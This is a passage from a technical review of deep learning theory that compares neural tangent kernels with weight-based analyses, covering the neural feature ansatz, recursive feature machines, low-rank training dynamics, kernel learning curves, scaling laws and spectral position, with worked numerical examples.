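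One of the authors also reported in the comments that the method had failed some simple checks. A three-layer ReLU network trained on five data points had learned a curve with two unexpected bumps. At the first bump, the calculation correctly predicted a higher output, but its most probable value was about 3, far above the network's actual output. At the second, it predicted a change in the opposite direction from the bump. The author suspected a misunderstanding of the theory or a mistake in the code, but the discussion did not establish the cause. Since the most probable output should equal the kernel regression prediction, the calculation may instead have been right and the finite network may not have followed its kernel.

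## What do the weights show that a kernel does not?

A kernel describes how a network's responses to different data points relate to one another, and very different weights can produce the same kernel. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x, the weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 2) and (2, 1) give the same function and the same NTK, but the two networks behave differently when their layers are treated differently. If training changes only the second layer, the kernel is w₁² times the input gram matrix, so the second network learns four times as fast as the first. Adding 1 to the hidden activation raises the output by w₂, which is 2 in the first network and 1 in the second.

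### Two networks with equal gram matrices

In a slightly larger example, two networks have all the same kernels over a dataset. Each network has two inputs (x₁ and x₂), two hidden ReLU neurons, and one output.

- Network A has the neurons ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), with output weights 3 and 4.
- Network B has the neurons ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) and ReLU(0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂), with output weights 5 and 0.

The dataset contains the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 1), which activate every neuron in both networks.

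| Measurement | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on the dataset | 7, 10 | 7, 10 |
| Feature kernel | (2, 3), (3, 5) | (2, 3), (3, 5) |
| Gradient kernel | 25 in every entry | 25 in every entry |
| NTK | (52, 78), (78, 130) | (52, 78), (78, 130) |
| Outputs after deleting the first neuron | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Outputs after deleting the second neuron | 3, 6 | 7, 10 |
| Output at a new input, (1, −1) | 3 | 0 |

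On the dataset, B's hidden activations are a mirror image of A's, and reflection preserves lengths and angles. The new input breaks the symmetry because it switches off a different neuron in each network. Without the ReLUs, the two networks would have the same outputs and kernels on every input, but deleting a neuron would still affect them differently.

Plain gradient descent keeps the outputs of networks A and B equal on the dataset as long as every neuron stays active there. Adam does not, because it rescales each weight's update separately. Its first step moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by about the learning rate η. If that step raises the output at (1, 1), the rise is about 16η in network A and 11.6η in network B.

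### What a kernel loses and keeps

These examples illustrate three kinds of information that a kernel leaves out.

- **Behaviour on other data.** A kernel over a dataset contains no entries for inputs outside it. Adding (1, −1) to the dataset would reveal the difference, since the NTK entry of that input with itself is 19 in network A and 1.96 in network B.
- **Large changes.** The NTK gives the first-order effect of a gradient step. Deleting a neuron is a large change, and usually not in a direction that a gradient step would take.
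- **Location and cause.** Kernels for separate layers can show which layer contributes to a pattern, but not which neurons produce it or which path it takes through the network.

Some of this loss is useful. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible orders, so the neurons of two networks must be matched up before their weights can be compared one by one, but their kernels can be compared without this step.

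We can also use kernels to compare networks of different widths. Suppose we replace a ReLU neuron with two copies of itself and divide each copy's incoming and outgoing weights by √2. The network is now wider, but its outputs, feature kernel and NTK are unchanged.

Researchers have used such comparisons to argue that different networks learn similar representations. Simon and colleagues review evidence of similarity across random initialisations, widths and architectures, and even between vision and language models. They also cite recent work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the similarity measure used.

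### The neural feature ansatz

The main bridge between weights and data-based summaries is the neural feature ansatz, a conjecture from Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. It relates a layer's weight gram matrix to the average gradient outer product (AGOP), which measures how sensitive the output is to each direction in the layer's input. If hᵢ is the layer's input for data point i, and ∇f(hᵢ) is the gradient of the output with respect to that input, the conjecture is

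WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ.

The right-hand side is the AGOP, so the layer should amplify an input direction in proportion to how strongly that direction affects the output. Computing the first layer's AGOP requires only the function, not the weights that produce it.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the conjecture on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, using ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They started the first layer close to zero and subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW, so this correlation is for the change in the weights during training, not the whole weight matrix. In a separate test on photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97 for each of four attributes, such as smiling or wearing a necktie.

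The conjecture gives a simple way to find which parts of an image a classifier uses. One network detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, but the diagonals of both matrices were largest around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with one person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points, to just above chance. Because this test changes the inputs directly, it is stronger evidence than the correlation between the matrices.

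### Learning features without a network

Any differentiable predictor has an AGOP, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it to add feature learning to kernel regression. Their method is called the recursive feature machine.

1. Start with a matrix M equal to the identity.
2. Fit kernel regression with the kernel exp(−γd), where γ is a constant and d² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z). M determines how much each input direction counts towards the distance d between x and z.
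3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted predictor and use it as the new M.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.

If the predictor in step 2 depends mostly on one input coordinate, the next kernel will give the most weight to differences in that coordinate. The table gives average accuracy on the 121 tabular tasks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.4% |
| Same kernel with M fixed | 83.8% |
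| Infinite-width NTK | 82.7% |
| Random forest | 82.0% |
| Neural network | 79.4% |

The recursive feature machine took 40 minutes for all the tasks, and the neural networks took five hours. The fixed NTK also beat the neural networks on these tasks, which suggests that many of them need little feature learning. On 12 face-classification tasks, the top eigenvector of M, the matrix that the recursive feature machine learns, had a correlation above 0.99 with the top eigenvector of a trained network's first-layer weight Gram matrix, so this part of the learned weights can be predicted without training a network. But the method learns only features of the raw input, so it has no counterpart to the deeper layers.

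### Why the two matrices become similar

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) explain the ansatz with the chain rule in *Feature learning as alignment*. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the output with respect to Wh at data point i. The gradient with respect to h is then Wᵀgᵢ, so the AGOP equals WᵀKW, where K is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ. The inner products of the same vectors gᵢ form the layer's gradient kernel, which Beaglehole and colleagues call the pre-activation tangent kernel.

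The ansatz therefore amounts to WᵀW ∝ WᵀKW. It holds trivially if K is the identity matrix, as it is on average when all the later layers are random and infinitely wide. The most general proof by Radhakrishnan and colleagues assumes such later layers and holds for any first-layer weights, trained or not.

In trained networks K is far from the identity, so something else must explain the match. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on a function that depends on only five input coordinates and found a similarity of 0.93 between the two matrices. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the similarity fell to 0.53. Much of the match therefore came from alignment between the eigenvectors of K and the directions of W.

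Gradient descent tends to produce this alignment from its first step. For inputs xᵢ and residuals rᵢ, the step changes W by an amount proportional to −Σᵢ rᵢgᵢxᵢᵀ. If W̄ is this change and 𝒦 is the gradient kernel, then, up to constants,

- W̄ᵀW̄ = Σᵢⱼ rᵢrⱼ 𝒦ᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼᵀ
- W̄ᵀKW̄ = Σᵢⱼ rᵢrⱼ (𝒦²)ᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼᵀ.

The two expressions differ only in whether 𝒦 or 𝒦² is in the middle. 𝒦 and 𝒦² are nearly proportional when one mode dominates, so low effective rank helps the ansatz hold. For the earlier kernel with one eigenvalue of 500.5 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.5, the cosine similarity between the kernel and its square is 0.9995. Beaglehole and colleagues proved that the similarity of the two expressions approaches 1 for high-dimensional inputs spread evenly over a sphere, in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. They also constructed a dataset for which this similarity is low, so it depends on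 the data as well as gradient descent.

The explanation covers only what training adds to the weights. If the initial weights are large, their random values can dominate WᵀW, and the ansatz then fails. Beaglehole and colleagues tested this by fixing the size of each layer's updates so that the first layer's weights had to move far from their initial values. The similarity then came close to 1 regardless of the initial weights' size, and the first layer reflected the five relevant coordinates more clearly.

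### Proofs, exceptions and a rival

Later work usually allows a power of the AGOP on the right-hand side of the ansatz. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the power is 1/L for linear networks with L layers. They assumed very small steps and balanced initial weights, for which the conserved difference between neighbouring layers' weight gram matrices is zero. The AGOP of a linear network is PᵀP, where P is the product of its weight matrices. For two balanced layers, W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of PᵀP, as in the exact equations for linear networks, and for L layers it is the L-th root.

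Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every step. If the weights start out unbalanced, this removes the imbalance exponentially fast, so the relation holds in the long run.

Non-linear networks can violate the ansatz even when they fit the target perfectly. Tansley and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with data spread evenly over the four quadrants. A network with two hidden neurons and no biases can represent this function in essentially one way, with W equal to the identity apart from the order and scale of the neurons. The AGOP has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, so no positive power of it is proportional to the identity. Wider networks can represent the same function with weights that satisfy the ansatz.

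This exception is also a reason to interpret high correlations carefully. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report Pearson correlations, which do not change when a constant is added to every entry of a matrix. Beaglehole and colleagues and Tansley and colleagues use cosine similarity, which such a constant can change.

| Example | WᵀW | AGOP | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
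| Exception from Tansley and colleagues | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.25), (0.25, 0.5) | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Network A above | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (9, 12), (12, 16) | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The matrices are not proportional in either row, yet one Pearson correlation is perfect. Cosine similarity can also be high without learning. In one five-layer linear network, Tansley and colleagues measured 0.915 before training and 1.000 afterwards. A high score is informative only when compared with a baseline, such as the untrained network or the randomised eigenvectors above.

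Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, in *FACT*, replace the conjecture with a relation that they can prove. Suppose training minimises the average loss plus a weight-decay penalty, (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights. At any point where training has fully converged, the gradient with respect to W is zero:

λW + (1/n) Σᵢ (∂ℓᵢ/∂(Whᵢ)) hᵢᵀ = 0,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on data point i. Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

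WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∂ℓᵢ/∂hᵢ) hᵢᵀ.

For example, we train the two-weight network on the single input 1 with target 1 and λ = 0.1. The square of each weight converges to 0.9, so the output is 0.9 and the residual is −0.1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the input is −0.1 × 0.9 = −0.09, and dividing by −0.1 gives 0.9, which equals w₁² as required. The ansatz with power ½ also holds here, since the AGOP is 0.81 and its square root is 0.9.

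On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new relation generally matched the trained weights better than the ansatz did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed training problems in which the ansatz's prediction was almost uncorrelated with the weights while their relation still held. But the two performed almost identically when used in a recursive feature machine, with average accuracies of 85.22% and 85.10% on tabular data. The researchers showed that, for one family of kernels, the two update rules add up the same terms with slightly different weightings, which may be why the ansatz usually works.

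The proved relation requires weight decay and holds only at convergence, because it is a rearrangement of the convergence condition. Training of large language models usually stops well before that point. Simon and colleagues describe the ansatz as heuristic and inexact, but note that it often predicts the top eigenvectors of the first layer's weight Gram matrix very accurately.

### How low-rank are the changes in the weights?

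Studying weights directly can also give simple descriptions. In *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*, Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) plot how one late layer's weights change in a linear network, a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. In each network, training noticeably changed only a small share of the singular values. They add that the theory of this effect is almost entirely limited to linear networks.

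*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to a two-layer non-linear network. If the network has K outputs, nearly all the change in the first layer's weights happens in a fixed subspace of 2K dimensions. The initial weights and the first gradient determine this subspace, so one can find it before training. With 32 inputs and 4 outputs, the subspace has 8 dimensions, and the weights hardly change in the other 24.

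When the initial weights are small, a smooth activation function has almost the same slope for every neuron and every input, so the first gradient is approximately a constant times W₂ᵀYXᵀ, where Y contains the targets and X the inputs. This matrix has rank at most K because W₂ has K rows. The gradient's main directions later drift, but by then the gradient is shrinking. The equal-slope approximation fails for ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 however small the weights are. In experiments, the supposedly inactive directions changed noticeably more in ReLU networks than in smooth ones.

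The theorem also assumes whitened inputs, a fixed second layer and several properties of the gradient that Xu and colleagues checked only by experiment. It requires fewer than half as many outputs as inputs, which rules out language models with tens of thousands of possible tokens. Even outside these assumptions, low-rank networks that started in the right subspaces classified images from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 almost as well as full networks did.

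This subspace comes from the task and the starting weights, and it includes directions with low curvature. It differs from the top subspace of the Hessian, where Song and colleagues found that training stalls.

### Does weight rank predict performance?

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single number computed from the weights can predict how good a language model is. They trained 108 models with 4 million to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 8 to 128 billion tokens. For each model, they computed the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which converts the final hidden activations into a score for every token. They calculated effective rank using Roy and Vetterli's entropy measure and expressed it as a percentage of the maximum possible rank.

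Models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss of about 6.5, effective rank ranged from 10% to 80%. Training settings explained much of this variation. Larger batches consistently raised effective rank but did not reliably improve the model, and weaker weight decay lowered effective rank with mixed effects on performance.

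Earlier studies had attributed saturation, in which a small model's loss gets worse late in training, to low effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues reproduced the configuration of Pythia-14M, changing only the arrangement of its attention layers. Pythia-14M's loss rose as its effective rank dropped sharply, but neither happened in the new model. Another version, trained with smaller batches on fewer tokens, had a low effective rank but no rise in loss, so low rank alone does not cause saturation.

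Effective rank was more useful for predicting how much performance a model loses when compressed. Models with very low-rank unembedding matrices lost the most after quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Low rank helps with a different kind of compression, which stores an m × n matrix of rank r as two factors with r(m + n) entries in total instead of mn. For a square matrix, this saves space only if r is less than half the width.

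*Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) changes weight decay to make this saving possible. Standard weight decay multiplies every singular value by the same factor, so it does not directly change the effective rank. The modified version subtracts the same amount from each singular value, which shrinks the small ones by a larger proportion.

| | Singular values | Effective rank |
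|---|---|---|
| Before | 10, 1, 0.1 | 1.42 |
| Standard decay by 5% | 9.5, 0.95, 0.095 | 1.42 |
| Spectral decay by 0.05 | 9.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 1.38 |

In a 257-million-parameter language model, spectral decay reduced the average effective rank of the weight matrices by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.1%. Replacing each matrix with a low-rank version at its effective rank preserved the model's quality, but reducing the rank further quickly damaged it. Accepting a 4% higher loss allowed a 500-million-parameter model to be compressed by a factor of 1.89 after spectral decay, compared with 1.14 after standard decay.

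These results are compatible with those of Kulkarni and colleagues because Andriianov and colleagues left out the unembedding matrix, whose rank hardly responded to spectral decay. Together they suggest that weight rank is a good guide to how far one can compress a matrix but a poor guide to the model's performance.

There is little evidence that rank measured on kernels predicts performance any better. Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the final-layer activations, whose squared singular values are the eigenvalues of that layer's feature kernel. This rank varied little between models and did not explain their differences in performance. They did not test the NTK. Baratin and colleagues did see the NTK's effective rank rise late in training under label noise as test accuracy fell, but this was within a single training run, not a comparison between models.

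Every rank measure ignores the task. A kernel with eigenvalues 9 and 1 has the same effective rank whichever mode the targets follow, but its kernel-target alignment is nine times higher if they follow the stronger one. There is no equally direct way to compare a weight matrix with a list of labels.

### A division of labour

Simon and colleagues propose that mechanistic interpretability and learning mechanics, their name for the mathematical theory of training, should support each other. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. In their view, learning mechanics makes quantitative predictions but is too low-level to explain what a network's computations mean. Interpretability can address meaning, but it relies heavily on human judgement and has few mathematical laws.

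One proposed task for learning mechanics is to test interpretability researchers' assumptions. Gram matrices can help test some of these assumptions more than others, because a layer's feature kernel determines its activations only up to rotation and reflection.

| Assumption | Can a feature kernel test it? |
|---|---|
| Features correspond to directions in activation space | Yes, because inner products are enough to fit a linear classifier |
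| Each feature is active on few inputs | Yes, because rotating the activations also rotates any sparse directions |
| Features and circuits sit in particular components | Only down to the layer |
| Complex computations combine simpler ones | No, because this requires the steps between layers |

Interpretability gives theorists specific findings to explain, such as the waves that networks use for modular addition. *Alternating Gradient Flows* explains the order in which those waves appear, with a theory that tracks individual neurons. The theory describes a two-layer network whose initial weights are so small that every neuron starts out dormant, meaning too small to affect the output.

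1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the current residuals. This correlation is its utility.
2. The neuron grows at a rate that depends on its utility, and the first to reach a threshold size becomes active.
3. The active neurons together reduce the loss until it levels off. This changes the residuals, and the remaining dormant neurons start again from step 1.

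In the simplest case, each neuron multiplies one input coordinate by two weights. Once its weights point in the best direction, the neuron's size grows as e^(gt), where g is the magnitude of the loss gradient for that coordinate. Starting from size 0.01, a neuron with g = 2 reaches size 1 at time 2.3, and one with g = 0.5 would reach it at time 9.2 if its gradient stayed the same.

The theory predicts when the loss will drop and which neuron will cause the drop, whereas a kernel could show only that a new pattern had become easier to learn. So far, the theory has been proved to match gradient descent only in this simplest case, as the initial weights approach zero.

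## Does the kernel predict test error and scaling laws?

A kernel may be enough to predict how accurate a network will be, even though it contains no information about individual neurons. If the kernel stays fixed during training, a formula gives the network's average test error from the kernel's eigenvalues and how much of the target function lies along each eigenfunction. The same formula offers an explanation of scaling laws, the power-law falls in error as data, model size or compute grows. It is less clear how much of this applies to a network whose kernel changes during training.

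### Learning curves for a fixed kernel

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated the average error of kernel regression for a given number of training examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derived a consistent result more simply. The modes here are functions over all possible inputs. Mode i has eigenvalue λᵢ, and the target contains an amount cᵢ of that mode. With n training examples and noiseless labels, the calculation has three steps.

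1. Find the threshold τ for which Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) = n.
2. Compute each mode's learnability, Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ). This is the fraction of the mode that regression recovers on average. It is close to 1 for eigenvalues far above τ and close to 0 for eigenvalues far below it.
3. The mean squared test error is E₀ Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² cᵢ², where E₀ = n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²) measures overfitting.

Step 1 makes the learnabilities add up to n, so each new example adds one unit to the total. Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved that this total is exact for every kernel. Raising one mode's eigenvalue therefore lowers the learnability of the others, so no kernel can learn every mode well. The error formula is less rigorous because it treats the modes as if they were independent Gaussian variables.

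For example, suppose a kernel has 10 strong modes with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 weak modes with eigenvalue 0.01. The last two columns give the error for a target of size 1 that lies entirely in one kind of mode.

| Examples | Threshold τ | Learnability, strong | Learnability, weak | Error, strong target | Error, weak target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.010 | 0.99 |
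| 500 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.0002 | 0.52 |

With 100 examples, the same kernel has an error of 1% on one target and 99% on another. With 20 examples, the error on a weak target exceeds 1, the error from always predicting zero, because regression fits the weak pattern with stronger ones. At 1,000 examples, almost as many as there are modes, E₀ is about 100, and regression would magnify any noise in the labels by that factor. A ridge, a small constant added to the kernel's diagonal, prevents this.

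### From power-law spectra to power-law errors

Now suppose that both lists fall as power laws, with λᵢ proportional to i^(−1−γ) and cᵢ² proportional to i^(−1−α). With n examples, the threshold is close to the n-th eigenvalue, so regression learns roughly the first n modes. The part of the target it misses is

Σ_{i>n} i^(−1−α) ≈ n^(−α)/α.

The partly learned modes add an error that shrinks at the same rate, as long as α is less than 2(1 + γ). The test error is then proportional to n^(−α), which is a scaling law. If α is 0.2, halving the error takes 32 times as much data.

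The power-law assumption about the eigenvalues is standard, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, list the NTK among the kernels that satisfy it. They also explain that training time t acts like the inverse of a ridge. Training for a time t therefore learns the modes with eigenvalues above about 1/t, and there are about t^(1/(1+γ)) of these. Model size can also limit the number of modes learned, because a linear model with P weights has at most P modes. Bahri and colleagues used this kind of cutoff to explain why larger models have lower errors.

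For γ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the table shows the effect of relaxing each limit when nothing else holds the model back.

| Ten times as much | Growth in modes learned | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 times | 37% |
| Training time | 4.6 times | 26% |
| Weights | 10 times | 37% |

In practice, the tightest limit determines the error. Simon, Dickens and colleagues use this to explain why a network's test error hardly depends on dataset size early in training, when time is the tightest limit. Data becomes the limit only later. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and kernel regression on MNIST both showed this pattern.

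### Tests on real data

The formula's predictions closely matched kernel regression on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and also matched real four-hidden-layer networks of width 500. These were small problems. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) tested the theory on the empirical NTKs of residual networks with 18 to 101 layers, some untrained and others already trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

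The true eigenvalues are hard to measure in such large kernels, because those computed from a sample approach them slowly. Wei and colleagues therefore used generalised cross-validation, a formula from the 1970s that needs only the training data:

predicted test error = training error ÷ [(1/n) Σ μ/(μ + λ̂ᵢ)]².

Here μ is the ridge and λ̂ᵢ are the eigenvalues of the training kernel matrix divided by n. For example, if every eigenvalue equals the ridge, the bracket is ½ and the predicted test error is four times the training error. Wei and colleagues proved that the formula is accurate whenever the kernel satisfies a standard law for large random matrices.

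They compared it with two common alternatives. One uses the eigenvalues but ignores which modes the target lies in, and the other uses the length of the fitted weight vector. The table gives each method's correlation with the true test error across many dataset sizes and ridge penalties.

| Data and network | Cross-validation formula | Eigenvalues only | Weight length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
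| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The eigenvalue method did worse even though Wei and colleagues tuned its two free parameters to fit the true test errors. The length of the fitted weights changed in the wrong direction, increasing as more data improved the predictions.

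Wei and colleagues also tested the power-law rule. They split the exponent α into γ, which measures how fast the eigenvalues fall, and δ, which measures alignment. The squared distance the weights must move to fit mode i is proportional to i^(−δ), so later modes need larger movements when δ is negative. Since cᵢ² is the eigenvalue times this squared distance, α = γ + δ.

| Data | Kernel | γ | δ | Predicted α | Measured α |
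|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | untrained | 0.657 | −0.462 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST | pretrained | 0.353 | −0.149 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10 | untrained | 0.535 | −0.468 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10 | pretrained | 0.270 | −0.089 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100 | untrained | 0.482 | −0.466 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | pretrained | 0.257 | −0.128 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

The eigenvalues of the pretrained kernels fall more slowly than those of the untrained kernels, so the pretrained kernels are further from low rank. They still learn faster because more of the target lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Baratin and colleagues, by contrast, saw the effective rank fall during training. They measured it on the task the network was learning, whereas Wei and colleagues transferred an ImageNet network to new tasks, which may explain the difference. In either case, a low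 effective rank alone does not indicate good generalisation.

The untrained kernels put the three datasets in the expected order of difficulty. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* similarly reports that linearised networks can rank some tasks by how hard they are for real networks, even when the two kinds of network differ greatly in accuracy. The initial kernel's alignment with a task may therefore be useful for judging the task's relative difficulty, even if it estimates the network's error poorly.

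### Real networks learn faster than their initial kernels

All of these tests check whether a formula predicts kernel regression, but in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) tested whether kernel regression predicts the network itself. They trained a small convolutional network, with 64 channels in its first layer, to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a dataset of synthetic images. They used NTK scaling and the same optimiser settings throughout, so that the network and its kernels would all agree at infinite width.

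The table gives the exponent with which classification error fell as the training set grew, and the increase in data needed to halve the error at that exponent.

| Predictor | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Kernel after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | 840 times |
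| Kernel after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | 1,300 times |

The network kept its advantage when Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran changed the training method. Its exponent was 0.333 with a learning rate three times higher, 0.262 with a rate ten times lower, and 0.294 with full-batch gradient descent. Widths of 16 and 1,024 gave 0.276 and 0.279.

With 4,000 training images, the network's error first fell as its width grew, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The effect was stronger in a five-layer network trained on 1,000 images to classify house numbers as odd or even. The wide networks trained under µP showed no such rise in error, so these results do not show that width is harmful in general.

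The trained kernels already contain much of what the network learned, so their error starts low and falls only slowly with extra data, which is why their exponents are low. The kernel from 64,000 images had a lower error than the one from 16,000, despite its slightly lower exponent. The real network improves faster because more data also improves its kernel. When Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran used trained kernels to learn from just 500 images, the error kept falling as the network that supplied the kernel was trained on more data, up to about a million images.

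The kernel also improved during a single run. For the first half-epoch it was nearly constant, and the network behaved like its initial kernel. After that, the kernel's test error fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales until epoch 32, when the network had fitted over 95% of its training images. This is compatible with the early slowdown that Fort and colleagues saw, because epochs 1 to 2 cover the same distance on a logarithmic scale as epochs 16 to 32, so a straight line means less and less change per epoch.

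### Targets on which a fixed kernel must do badly

For some targets, the gap follows from the conservation of learnability. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, and the target is a cubic pattern along one unknown direction. The infinite-width NTK of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, so all 171,600 independent cubic patterns have the same eigenvalue and therefore the same learnability. With 10,000 examples, the learnability of each is at most 10,000/171,600 = 0.058, and the test error is at least (1 − 0.058)² = 0.89.

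A network that learns features can instead find the direction, which takes only 100 numbers to describe, and then fit a curve in one variable. Simon and colleagues review several proofs that networks need fewer examples than kernels when the inputs are Gaussian and the target depends on one or a few directions. The number of examples a network needs depends on the target and the training method.

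A target that is hard for a kernel may be hard for a network too. The parity function multiplies a list of numbers that are each +1 or −1. Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved that for lists of 31 numbers, any kernel that treats all directions alike needs at least 537 million examples, a quarter of all possible lists, to reach a squared error of 0.25. But they describe parity as hard for common learning algorithms in general, so this bound alone does not show an advantage for networks.

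### Is a description by the final kernel a prediction?

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran confirmed earlier findings that kernel regression with a network's final kernel closely matches the network's test error when both are trained on the same n images. The regression also performed about as well as the network when trained on n new images, so the kernel had not simply memorised the labels of the network's training set.

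By the time this kernel is available, however, it is easier to measure the test error directly. The result is useful as an explanation because it shows that the change in the kernel, together with a regression using the changed kernel, is enough to account for the network's accuracy. It doesn't predict either the change or the accuracy.

| Kernel | When it becomes available | How well it matches the network |
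|---|---|---|
| Initial kernel | before training | learns more slowly from extra data |
| Kernel from a smaller training run | after the smaller run | does not reproduce the scaling exponent |
| Final kernel of the same run | after training | close match |
| Pretrained kernel, used on a new task | before training on that task | fairly close on several image datasets |

The last row is a real prediction because the kernel is available before any training on the new task. On CIFAR-100, for example, the pretrained kernel misclassified 19.0% of test images, compared with 15.9% for a fine-tuned network.

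### Spectral position

Nikolaou and colleagues use the changing kernel to ask a different question: which modes are reducing the loss at a given moment? With small steps, the loss falls at the rate gᵀKg, where g lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs (the residuals, for squared loss). This rate is also the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the weights. Writing g in terms of the modes vₖ gives

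gᵀKg = Σ λₖ (vₖ · g)².

Now let pₖ be mode k's share of the trace, and sₖ the share of g's squared length that lies along mode k. Then

gᵀKg = ‖g‖² × trace(K) × Σ sₖpₖ.

The first factor is the scale of the loss gradient, and the second is the scale of the network's response to changes in its weights. The third, the spectral position, is the average normalised eigenvalue, with each eigenvalue weighted by how much of the remaining error lies along its eigenvector.

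For example, a kernel might have three modes with normalised eigenvalues 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Early in training, the gradient shares might be 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, which give a spectral position of 0.72 + 0.012 + 0.001 = 0.73. Once the network has fitted the strong mode, the shares might be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which give 0.08 + 0.045 + 0.03 = 0.155. If the other two factors stayed the same, the loss would fall about a fifth as fast.

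Dividing the squared length of the weight gradient by the other two factors gives the spectral position without computing the kernel.

### Larger models reach further into the tail

Nikolaou and colleagues trained Llama 2-style models with 1.2 million to 134 million weights on a collection of short stories. They also trained smaller models, with up to 12.5 million weights, to predict images pixel by pixel. In both cases, spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off in small models but kept falling in larger ones and ended lower. The researchers call this ability to keep learning from weak modes spectral reach, and suggest that it is why larger models achieve lower losses.

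Two further experiments examined the role of feature learning. One trained vision transformers of five sizes under µP, to rule out that larger models reached a lower spectral position only because their features changed by different amounts. The larger models still reached a lower spectral position. The other experiment trained only the last layer. Spectral position fell further when the frozen layers came from a trained network than when they were random.

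When all layers were training, the kernel's trace also grew, which offset roughly a factor of ten of the fall in spectral position. The trace stayed constant with random frozen layers.

However, a low spectral position can have other causes. If all n eigenvalues are equal, the spectral position is 1/n whatever the network has learned, so a flatter spectrum can lower it without any shift in the error. A low value can also mean that learning has stopped, as in the two-weight network, where a residual along (2, −1) has a spectral position of 0. The measure therefore has to be read together with the loss.

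In the most direct check, Nikolaou and colleagues computed the kernel's modes for a model with 3.8 million weights, using one story and 40 of the possible output tokens. After training, the error had indeed shifted towards weaker modes, but only moderately. They expect a larger shift on the full data, where they could not compute the modes.

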